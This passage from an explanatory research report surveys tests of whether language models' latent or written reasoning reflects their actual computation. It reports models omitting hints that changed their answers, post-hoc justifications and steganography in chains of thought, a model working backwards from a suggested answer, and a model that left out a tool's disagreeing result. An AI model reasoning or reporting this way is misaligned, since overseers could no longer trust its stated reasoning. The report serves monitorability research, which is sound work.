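| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Pause model | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

On GPT-2, the pause model has the most readable results but loses only 5 points, while Coconut loses 28. The readability of the tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

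The mixed-stage Coconut on GPT-2 does better without its latent tokens. Its training kept returning to stages with more written steps, so it may write out its reasoning when the latent tokens are missing. Its 39.1 percent without them is close to the written-reasoning model's 41.9 percent, which fits this explanation. If so, the score without latent tokens measures how well the model reasons in writing, not how well it answers without reasoning.

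### Tracing the source of an answer

Removing tokens can reveal whether a model needs them, but a model that manages without them may still use them when they are there. To test this, the researchers used causal tracing. They ran a model on one question and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on a partner question with a different answer, restored the saved states at chosen positions in one layer, and measured how far this brought back the original output:

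IE = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

IE is the indirect effect. D measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the original run, either after the restoration (patched) or without it (corrupted). An IE of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means the restoration moved the probabilities further from the original run's.

On ProsQA, restoring all the question positions recovered about 90 percent of the original output, while restoring the latent positions recovered almost none. On arithmetic, both sets of positions mattered. The following figures for GPT-2 use the paper's average distances.

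| Model | All question positions restored | All latent positions restored |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 52% | 69% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 50% | 64% |
| CODI | 60% | 48% |
| Pause model | 54% | 43% |

For CODI, restoring the question recovered more than restoring the latent tokens in these averages, but less in the paper's layer-by-layer comparison. Restoring a single latent token recovered at most 40 percent in Coconut and 23 percent in CODI, less than restoring the full set. With Llama, restoring the latent tokens helped CODI considerably but Coconut only a little.

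### Influence concentrated in a few directions

A latent token in GPT-2 has 768 entries, but the answer is sensitive to relatively few combinations of them, called directions. The researchers calculated how small changes to each token would affect the error on the correct answer, and kept the directions that accounted for 95 percent of this sensitivity. On arithmetic, they kept an average of 127 directions for Coconut and 36 for CODI. On ProsQA, they kept 12 for Coconut and 33 for CODI.

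Deleting the sensitive directions lowered Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 percent and CODI's from 41.8 to 35.7 percent. Deleting as many random directions lowered Coconut's accuracy by about 1 point and left CODI's almost unchanged. A number that lies mostly outside the sensitive directions could be easy to read but have little effect on the answer.

On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions changed accuracy by less than 1 point, but amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34 percent of Coconut's answers and 49 percent of the pause model's. Amplifying random directions changed about 1 percent of answers. The paper concludes that a direction's influence is a matter of degree, and that sorting directions into "used" and "unused" is too crude.

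The arithmetic results support this better than the amplification does, because the amplified vectors are nothing like what the model normally receives. In the clearest case, the mixed-stage Coconut, deleting the sensitive directions cut accuracy from 30.8 to 9.9 percent, even though removing the tokens altogether improved it. The model doesn't need the tokens, but their content strongly affects its answer when they are present.

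### Readings that models share can reflect real calculations

The comparison models don't show that the readable numbers are meaningless. A pause model has no feedback, but its 12 layers at every position can work out 10 × 3 = 30 while processing the question, so its readings may reflect a real calculation. The pause model on GPT-2 also solves more problems than a GPT-2 trained only to answer immediately (26.4 percent, against about 17 percent in earlier experiments), so the latent positions or the staged training evidently help.

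Given this comparison, a readable 30 does not show that feedback plays a special role. Feedback may still matter, since Coconut is 9 points more accurate than the pause model on arithmetic, a difference that the hit rates do not reflect.

Liang and Pan, and the patching experiments on word problems, also provide direct evidence that CODI uses some of the values. This evidence holds whether or not the same numbers appear in another model. The same kind of patching could show whether the pause model uses its numbers too.

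In determining which solution a model follows, how the model uses a number matters more than where the number came from. If a pause model calculates 9 inside its layers and then doubles it, it has followed a solution that goes through 9, just as Coconut would have by feeding its hidden states back as input.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* acknowledges that more than one explanation may also fit the results of interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how serious this problem is. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria.

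Researchers trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several calculations can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether the inputs match and reverses the result. The network is small enough for a computer to list its possible subnetworks and check each one.

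To explain how a network computes XOR, Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly by themselves, and then for logical operations that fit each circuit's neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they patched the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output was the one the algorithm predicted. The score is the share of input pairs for which the prediction is right:

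IIA = share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output

Both algorithms had perfect intervention interchange accuracy (IIA), and the search found 159 ways of matching them to the network. Replacing the 16 in the team problem with a 20 is a test with the same logic, so a perfect result on it would not prove that only one solution fits.

Larger networks had more explanations: as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation under the first method, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match under the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of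 explanations, but only up to about four operations.

These counts probably overstate the problem for arithmetic. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from slight noise in training, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The numbers in a word problem can take many values, so they allow many more tests. Many of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues print also differ by only one logical operation. But they point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why. It is hard to see how having more places to look would make explanations unique.

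### Rival solutions that survive a patching test

The ducks problem shows how this could happen with solution traces. Suppose a model subtracts both uses at once, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and stores the 16 and the 9 in one vector so that an experimenter can adjust either number separately. A trained probe could still recover a 7 from that vector, since 16 − 9 = 7, even though the model never added 3 and 4.

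The experimenter changes this apparent 7 to an 8 and leaves the 16 alone, which requires changing the stored 9 to an 8. The model doubles the 8 and answers 16. The solution through 7 predicts the same answer, because (16 − 8) × 2 = 16. A patching test would therefore confirm that solution, even though the model didn't use it.

| Explanation | Change to the vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
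| 3 + 4 = 7, then (16 − 7) × 2 | 7 becomes 8 | 16 |
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 | 9 becomes 8 | 16 |

Vocabulary projection is less prone to this mistake than a trained probe, because a 7 that can only be derived from other values won't necessarily rank among the top tokens.

Preferring the simplest explanation won't always help. Méloux and colleagues ask why one should reject an explanation because it needs one more component than another. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. In the ducks problem, the model can only follow the solution through 7 if it adds 3 and 4 before it subtracts. An experimenter could look for a 7 in earlier layers or positions, change it there, and check whether the later 9 changes too. If no such 7 exists, the solution through 7 loses most of its support, even if the first patch worked well.

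Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers could likewise accept either account of the ducks problem. The choice matters if the model makes mistakes, because a model that adds badly would get the 7 wrong under one account but would never do that addition under the other.

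## Testing whether a written chain of thought is faithful

A written chain of thought can be read without decoding, but it may not describe the solution the model used. For the ducks problem, a model might write the more common solution, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, after reaching 18 another way, for example by pricing all 16 eggs at $32 and deducting $6 and $8. Researchers therefore test written reasoning too, by changing the prompt, the text or the model's weights and seeing how this affects the answer.

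### Faithful, correct and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as how closely the steps in the text correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used.

A written solution can be correct but unfaithful, like the one that goes through 9 when the model went through 32. If a model adds Bailey's $40 allowance to her $100 when it should subtract it, and writes 100 + 40 = 140, the text is wrong but faithful, because it describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the text is to a reader, who usually can't see the model's computation.

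*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a definition of faithfulness that doesn't require looking inside the model. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. The explanation is faithful if it improves the predictions. This is easy to measure, but the solutions through 9 and 32 give the same answer for any numbers, so the test can't distinguish them unless the model makes mistakes.

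*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which readable reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, even though the words don't reflect it. Or it may hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Giving the model hints can expose justifications written afterwards, changing the steps can show whether their content matters, and paraphrasing can destroy hidden information. The paper recommends using all of these tests because none detects every failure.

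### Adding a hint

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

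The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer suggested by an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic. If a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, an unmentioned feature could not change the answer while the reasoning stayed much the same. When this happens, the feature must have affected the answer in some other way.

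Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, with questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned them in less than 2 percent of cases.

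Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the prompt, and the acknowledgement rate depended heavily on that text's content.

| Hint | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
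| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had little relation to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the studies.

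The measured faithfulness rate depends a good deal on the choice of judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A keyword search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent. Adding a panel of language models to decide the unclear cases raised it to 82.6 percent. A separate judge, which asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 69.7 percent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. A difference between two studies' results may therefore be due more to their judges than to their models.

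It also matters whether the judge reads the models' reasoning or only their final responses. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final responses.

### Hints and the models of 2026

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its recent models seldom used such hints, which made the test uninformative. An informal replication in 2026 tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found that all still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But for many of the newest models, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a mention of the hint that appears in the full text.

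All thirty models acknowledged hints less often when the hints were correct than when they were wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some models would have found the right answer on a second attempt without any hint, and excluding questions that a model sometimes solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points.

If a prompt includes a correct hint, the model can copy the hinted answer or work it out. Both give the right answer, so the answer doesn't show which the model did, just as it doesn't when a problem has two valid solutions. Reasoning that contains only the calculation could be a complete account or a justification for an answer the model had already taken from the hint. A wrong hint is a better test because no valid calculation leads to the hinted answer.

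Developers publish little that can be used to compare the faithfulness of their models. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness results but measure them differently, that Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically, and that none of the three covers every type of failure. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI also reports that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than its predecessors. This removes one reason to trust the written reasoning, though it doesn't make that reasoning unfaithful.

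### Clues that take some working out

A model can use a simple clue, such as a professor's opinion, without writing out any reasoning. In 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested whether models also leave out clues they have to work out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote 131 clues, ranging from small puzzles to plainly stated answers, and paired them with mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

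METR distinguishes strict faithfulness, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, from relaxed faithfulness, which also accepts a text that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7 to reach 23. The text gives a false source for the calculation but shows the calculation, so it meets only the relaxed standard.

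METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three plausibly failed the relaxed standard. A second language model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, recognised 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 percent of those that did not. However, METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them more open about using them.

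These results suggest that written steps are most trustworthy when the model needs them. A large model can probably solve the ducks problem in a single pass and write any valid solution afterwards, so its written steps are weak evidence of which solution it used. In a long calculation, the model has to store some results in the text, so it is harder to write one solution while using another.

### Changing the written steps

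Researchers can edit a written chain of thought to test whether it affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' reasoning, reworded it, or cut it short, and then asked for the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part that was changed.

The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Rewording the steps did not remove the benefit of writing them out, which is evidence against steganography, where the model hides information in its wording. Extra computation alone did not explain the benefit either. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning by these measures.

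That last finding has a less worrying explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether the finding holds for other models, and its title suggests that a model can score as unfaithful because it is accurate. A strong model that can answer immediately will give the same answer without its text, so the test scores it as unfaithful, while a weak model that needs the text scores as faithful. The measure can therefore reflect how hard the task is for the model. It also can't show that the text is false, since a model may do the same calculation internally and then write it down accurately.

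When a test plants a mistake in the chain of thought, the model may correct it without saying so, and the test then underestimates how much the model relies on the text. The model may also follow the mistake even though it would normally have calculated the value itself, in which case the test overestimates that reliance.

Resampling avoids inserting unnatural text into the chain of thought. The researcher deletes a step, lets the model write a new one and continue to the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer changes whenever the step takes a different value, the step probably matters. But when the new step belongs to another valid solution, the answer stays the same. In the ducks problem, a hundred new first steps might include 9, 7, 13 and 32, all followed by the answer 18. The researcher would learn from the counts which solutions the model tends to write, but not which one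 it uses.

### Making the model unlearn a step

Deleting a step from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model's weights. They call dependence on the text contextual faithfulness, and agreement between the text and what the weights encode parametric faithfulness. Their test works as follows:

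1. The model writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. The researchers split the reasoning into sentences.
3. They train a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely, adjusting only certain weights that seem to store facts.
4. They ask the modified copy for an answer without any written reasoning.
5. They start again from the original model for each of the other sentences.

The chain of thought counts as faithful if removing at least one sentence changes the answer. A finer measure shows how much each sentence contributes:

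FF-soft = p(original answer | original model) − p(original answer | modified model)

The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Otherwise the two answers may come from different computations.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets. The unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentences by 19 to 72 percent on average, while the models' general knowledge scores hardly changed. Between 22 and 71 percent of the chains of thought counted as faithful. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, more chains counted as faithful with unlearning than when the researchers planted a mistake in the text. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the figures were 39.6 percent with unlearning and 16.2 percent with planted mistakes. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA,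 they were 22.2 and 49.7 percent.

The researchers describe their figures as a lower bound. When unlearning doesn't change the answer, the text may be unfaithful, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may still have another valid way to reach the answer. The test can't distinguish these cases, so on problems with many solutions an unchanged answer is weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

The figures can also be too high, because unlearning can change an answer by accident. As a control, the researchers checked 20 other questions from the same dataset after each round of unlearning. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, 3.9 percent of those answers changed. The chains of thought had about five sentences, and a chain passed the test if unlearning any one of them changed the answer. If accidental changes were independent, about 18 percent of chains would pass by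 accident (1 − 0.961⁵). The reported rate was 68.6 percent, so accidental changes may explain some of it but can't explain most.

The study also measured plausibility by asking people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the steps' measured effect. Excluding steps whose removal made the original answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27. Readers are evidently poor at identifying the steps that affect the model's answer.

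### Whether the tests agree

These tests do not all seem to measure the same property. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models to score better on one measure at a time and checked whether they also improved on the others. Contextual and parametric faithfulness were related, but not equally in both directions. Gains on one contextual measure did not consistently carry over even to other contextual measures. The thesis recommends reporting them as a family instead of treating them as interchangeable.

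Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic tests of faithfulness with human labels. They used AUROC, which measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling reasoning unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong scored 0.696, at least as high as any purpose-built test, because 69 percent of the reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers.

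Among correct answers, the purpose-built measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 and a language model acting as judge scored 0.830. Among wrong answers, none of the measures was detectably better than chance, and the judge scored 0.679. The correct answers matter more for identifying which of several valid solutions a model used. The judge's score on them is limited evidence that it can do this, because the score measures agreement with human labels, and people who read a tidy, valid solution have little reason to suspect that the model used a different one.

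### Is an omitted hint only an omission?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating written reasoning as an explanation of what a model did. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that much of the case for unfaithfulness rests on tests of whether the written reasoning mentions a hint that affected the answer. They argue that a short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so leaving out a hint may make the text incomplete without making its stated steps false.

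In three small models, the researchers found that at least 80 percent of the switched answers failed the hint test. They then applied two other tests to these failures. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent. Using unlearning, they found at least one influential step in at least half of the eligible cases for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma-3-4B did better on the replacement test and worse on the unlearning test.

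Next, they sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning in general, even in responses that didn't mention it.

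They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and cₕ the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

Direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 5 percent. Adding only the hint raises it to 35 percent, and replacing only the reasoning raises it to 45 percent. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. The indirect effect of the professor's hint was above zero for all three models and datasets, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, which means the reasoning still influenced the answer.

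This is a fair criticism of using hint tests alone, but it doesn't show that the chains of thought that failed were faithful. A model can have a high faithful@k even if it rarely mentions the hint. If 13 of 128 responses mention it, the score at k = 16 is 0.84, even though about 90% of responses leave it out. Someone monitoring a model normally reads one response rather than picking the best of 16.

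Sampling more responses also made little difference for two of the three hints, the one in the metadata and the one that marked the answer with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such different curves would be unlikely if models mentioned hints at random, but the curves could also differ because a single response is more likely to mention some hints than others. For example, a hint mentioned in only one of 128 responses would score 0.125 at k = 16.

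A hint can change the answer indirectly, through the written reasoning, and that reasoning may still be unfaithful. The hint could lead a model to write a one-sided argument for the hinted option and then choose that option because of the argument. The text would affect the answer without revealing that the hint had biased the argument. Similarly, if the answer changes when three dots replace the text, the model used the text, but the text may still describe the computation inaccurately.

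The language model that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Its precision was 36 percent, and its recall was 31 percent, meaning it missed more than two thirds of the mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests on texts without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. This supports their claim that a failed hint test doesn't prove unfaithfulness, but not the stronger claim that most omissions are harmless.

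### Two solutions to the ducks problem

None of these tests was designed to decide between valid solutions. Suppose again that a model writes the solution through 9 but may have used the one through 32. A professor's hint that the answer is $26 could make the model adopt that answer without mentioning the hint. That would show that the chain of thought was unfaithful in the hinted run, but not whether the model goes through 9 or 32 when it reaches $18 without the hint.

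The other tests make these predictions if the model gets its answer through either the written 9 or an internally computed 32:

| Change | Through 9 | Through 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the text | 18 | 18 |
| Replace the text with the solution through 32 | 18 | 18 |
| Stop the text after the 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Change the 9 to 11 and stop there | 22 | 18 |
| Unlearn 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and ask for the answer directly | Probably changes | 18, if other arithmetic is intact |

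Replacing one valid solution with the other can't test whether the written chain of thought is faithful, because both lead to 18. The experimenter has to corrupt a value that distinguishes the two solutions, remove everything after it, including the old answer, and make the model answer immediately so that it can't write a correction. Replacing a value in a latent token works the same way.

An answer of 22 shows that the model used the number in the text. As with latent tokens, an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have calculated 32 instead or recalculated the 9 from the question. The experimenter could also give the model a text that begins 2 × 16 = 34. If it answers 34 − 6 − 8 = 20, it can continue either solution when given the start of one. That would favour the solution the model wrote in the original run, but the model could still have had the answer before it started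 writing.

Unlearning avoids this problem because the model answers without any text, but it is hard to limit unlearning to a single calculation. Training a model against 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 could damage its subtraction in general, which the solution through 32 also needs. A useful control would be to give the modified model the line 2 × 16 = 32 and check that it can still finish the solution. Tutek and colleagues chose questions about facts partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

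An experimenter could also make the model unlearn 2 × 16 = 32, a step it never wrote. If unlearning this step changed the direct answer, unlearning the written step did not, and both sets of controls held, the model probably wrote one valid solution and used the other. If the answer changed only when the model unlearned both steps, either solution was probably enough by itself.

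## Comparing the written solution with the internal one

Tests on a written chain of thought can show that a model didn't depend on the written steps, but not what it did instead. To find that out, researchers have to study both the text and the model's internal computation for the same problem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024 that has no latent tokens.

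### Adding 36 and 59

When the researchers asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But they found separate calculations running in parallel inside the model.

| Part of the calculation | Written explanation | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves 5 | A 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
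| Size of the sum | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 tens | About 36 plus about 60 is near 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

The explanation is partly right, since both the written and internal solutions combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. They differ in the tens digit, which the model got from an estimate of the whole sum. The estimate of 92 helps tell the two solutions apart, because the school method never produces it.

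Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through a different process, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so unlike a chain of thought, the explanation could not have helped produce the 95. If the model had written the steps first, it could have read the carried 1 from its own text. The case shows that a model can misdescribe a calculation it did in its hidden states, which is a weaker finding than showing that the steps it writes before answering are false.

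### How an attribution graph is built

The researchers found these calculations with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a replacement for the MLPs made of "features", units that more often have one recognisable meaning. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

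To label a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It also activates in a table of astronomical measurements, at a point where adding a duration to a starting time gives a number ending in 5.

The graph has a node for each active feature, and arrows for the effects of features on each other. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is:

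A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active s is, and w(s→t) is how strongly its output feeds into t on this prompt. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, s adds 0.6 to the input of t. A feature's total input is the sum of all the arrows into it. The sum works only because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run.

A program then removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand.

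### How well the addition graph holds up

A replacement model can give the right outputs by a different method from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the addition graph on the original model. They reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and observed how the other features changed. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit calculation but left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. Reversing the features for the sizes of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last digit.

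These results are good evidence that the model does two separate calculations, but weaker evidence about the details. If removing the 6 makes the model add 9 and 9, removing the 9 should make it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The tests are also coarse, because the researchers usually change several features together and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

Much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, and the graph represents what the replacement misses as "error nodes", which have no readable meaning and no incoming arrows. The graph also doesn't show why the model attends to one position rather than another. When the model chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked that answer to features marking the correct option, but didn't show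 what identified 1945 as correct.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The addition case therefore shows that a model's written account can differ from its computation, but not how often this happens.

### More than one route in the same run

A graph can also show a model taking two routes at once. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. An explanation that mentions Texas would correctly describe one route but leave out the other. In such a run, there may be no single answer to the question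 of which solution the model followed.

The method can also follow intermediate results in arithmetic. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards saying 9 and also activated later features that used the 9 as a step towards 27. Another valid solution is to add 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, which gives 27 without calculating 9. The graph is evidence for the route through 9, although a second route could be hidden in the error nodes.

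### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Hint tests show that a suggestion changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this happened in one written solution. The problem was to find the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The prompt said that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model's written solution gave a value for the cosine and then multiplied it by 5. But internally, the model got that value by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, which gives 0.8.

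Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from writing 0.8. Changing the suggested answer also changed the written steps, which consistently ended at the new suggestion. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root of 64 as 8 and gave the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested.

In the cosine problem, the text is unfaithful because it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation from the question. This is true even though 0.8 × 5 = 4 is correct and the model could read the written 0.8 when it gave its final answer. The numbers in the text and in the model are the same, and only the direction of the calculation differs, so a search for known intermediate results would find the 0.8 without detecting the difference.

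The graph doesn't explain why the model turned to the suggestion, since that depends on attention. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find. Both facts make it hard to say how well the method would work on an ordinary solution that nobody suspects.

### Turning a vector into sentences

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. A newer group of tools translates a hidden state directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

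L = average of |h − R(z)|²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its description leads to a closer match. The researchers report the quality of the match as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of |h − h̄|²

A reconstructor that always returned the average hidden state, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

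This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text that led to each hidden state, and added a penalty to discourage the verbaliser from drifting too far. To check for hidden codes in the finished systems, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

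They also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's hidden state. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time.

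One of their cases compares a model's response to an arithmetic problem with its internal computation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. Both methods indicate that the reported number didn't come from the tool, although a reader of the response would naturally assume that it did.

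### Whether sentences could reveal a missed solution

Sentences can express things that vocabulary projection usually can't, such as operations and decimals. For example, a description could in principle show that the model subtracts the eggs Janet eats and bakes from the 16 her ducks lay, which would distinguish this subtraction from an unrelated calculation that also gives 9.

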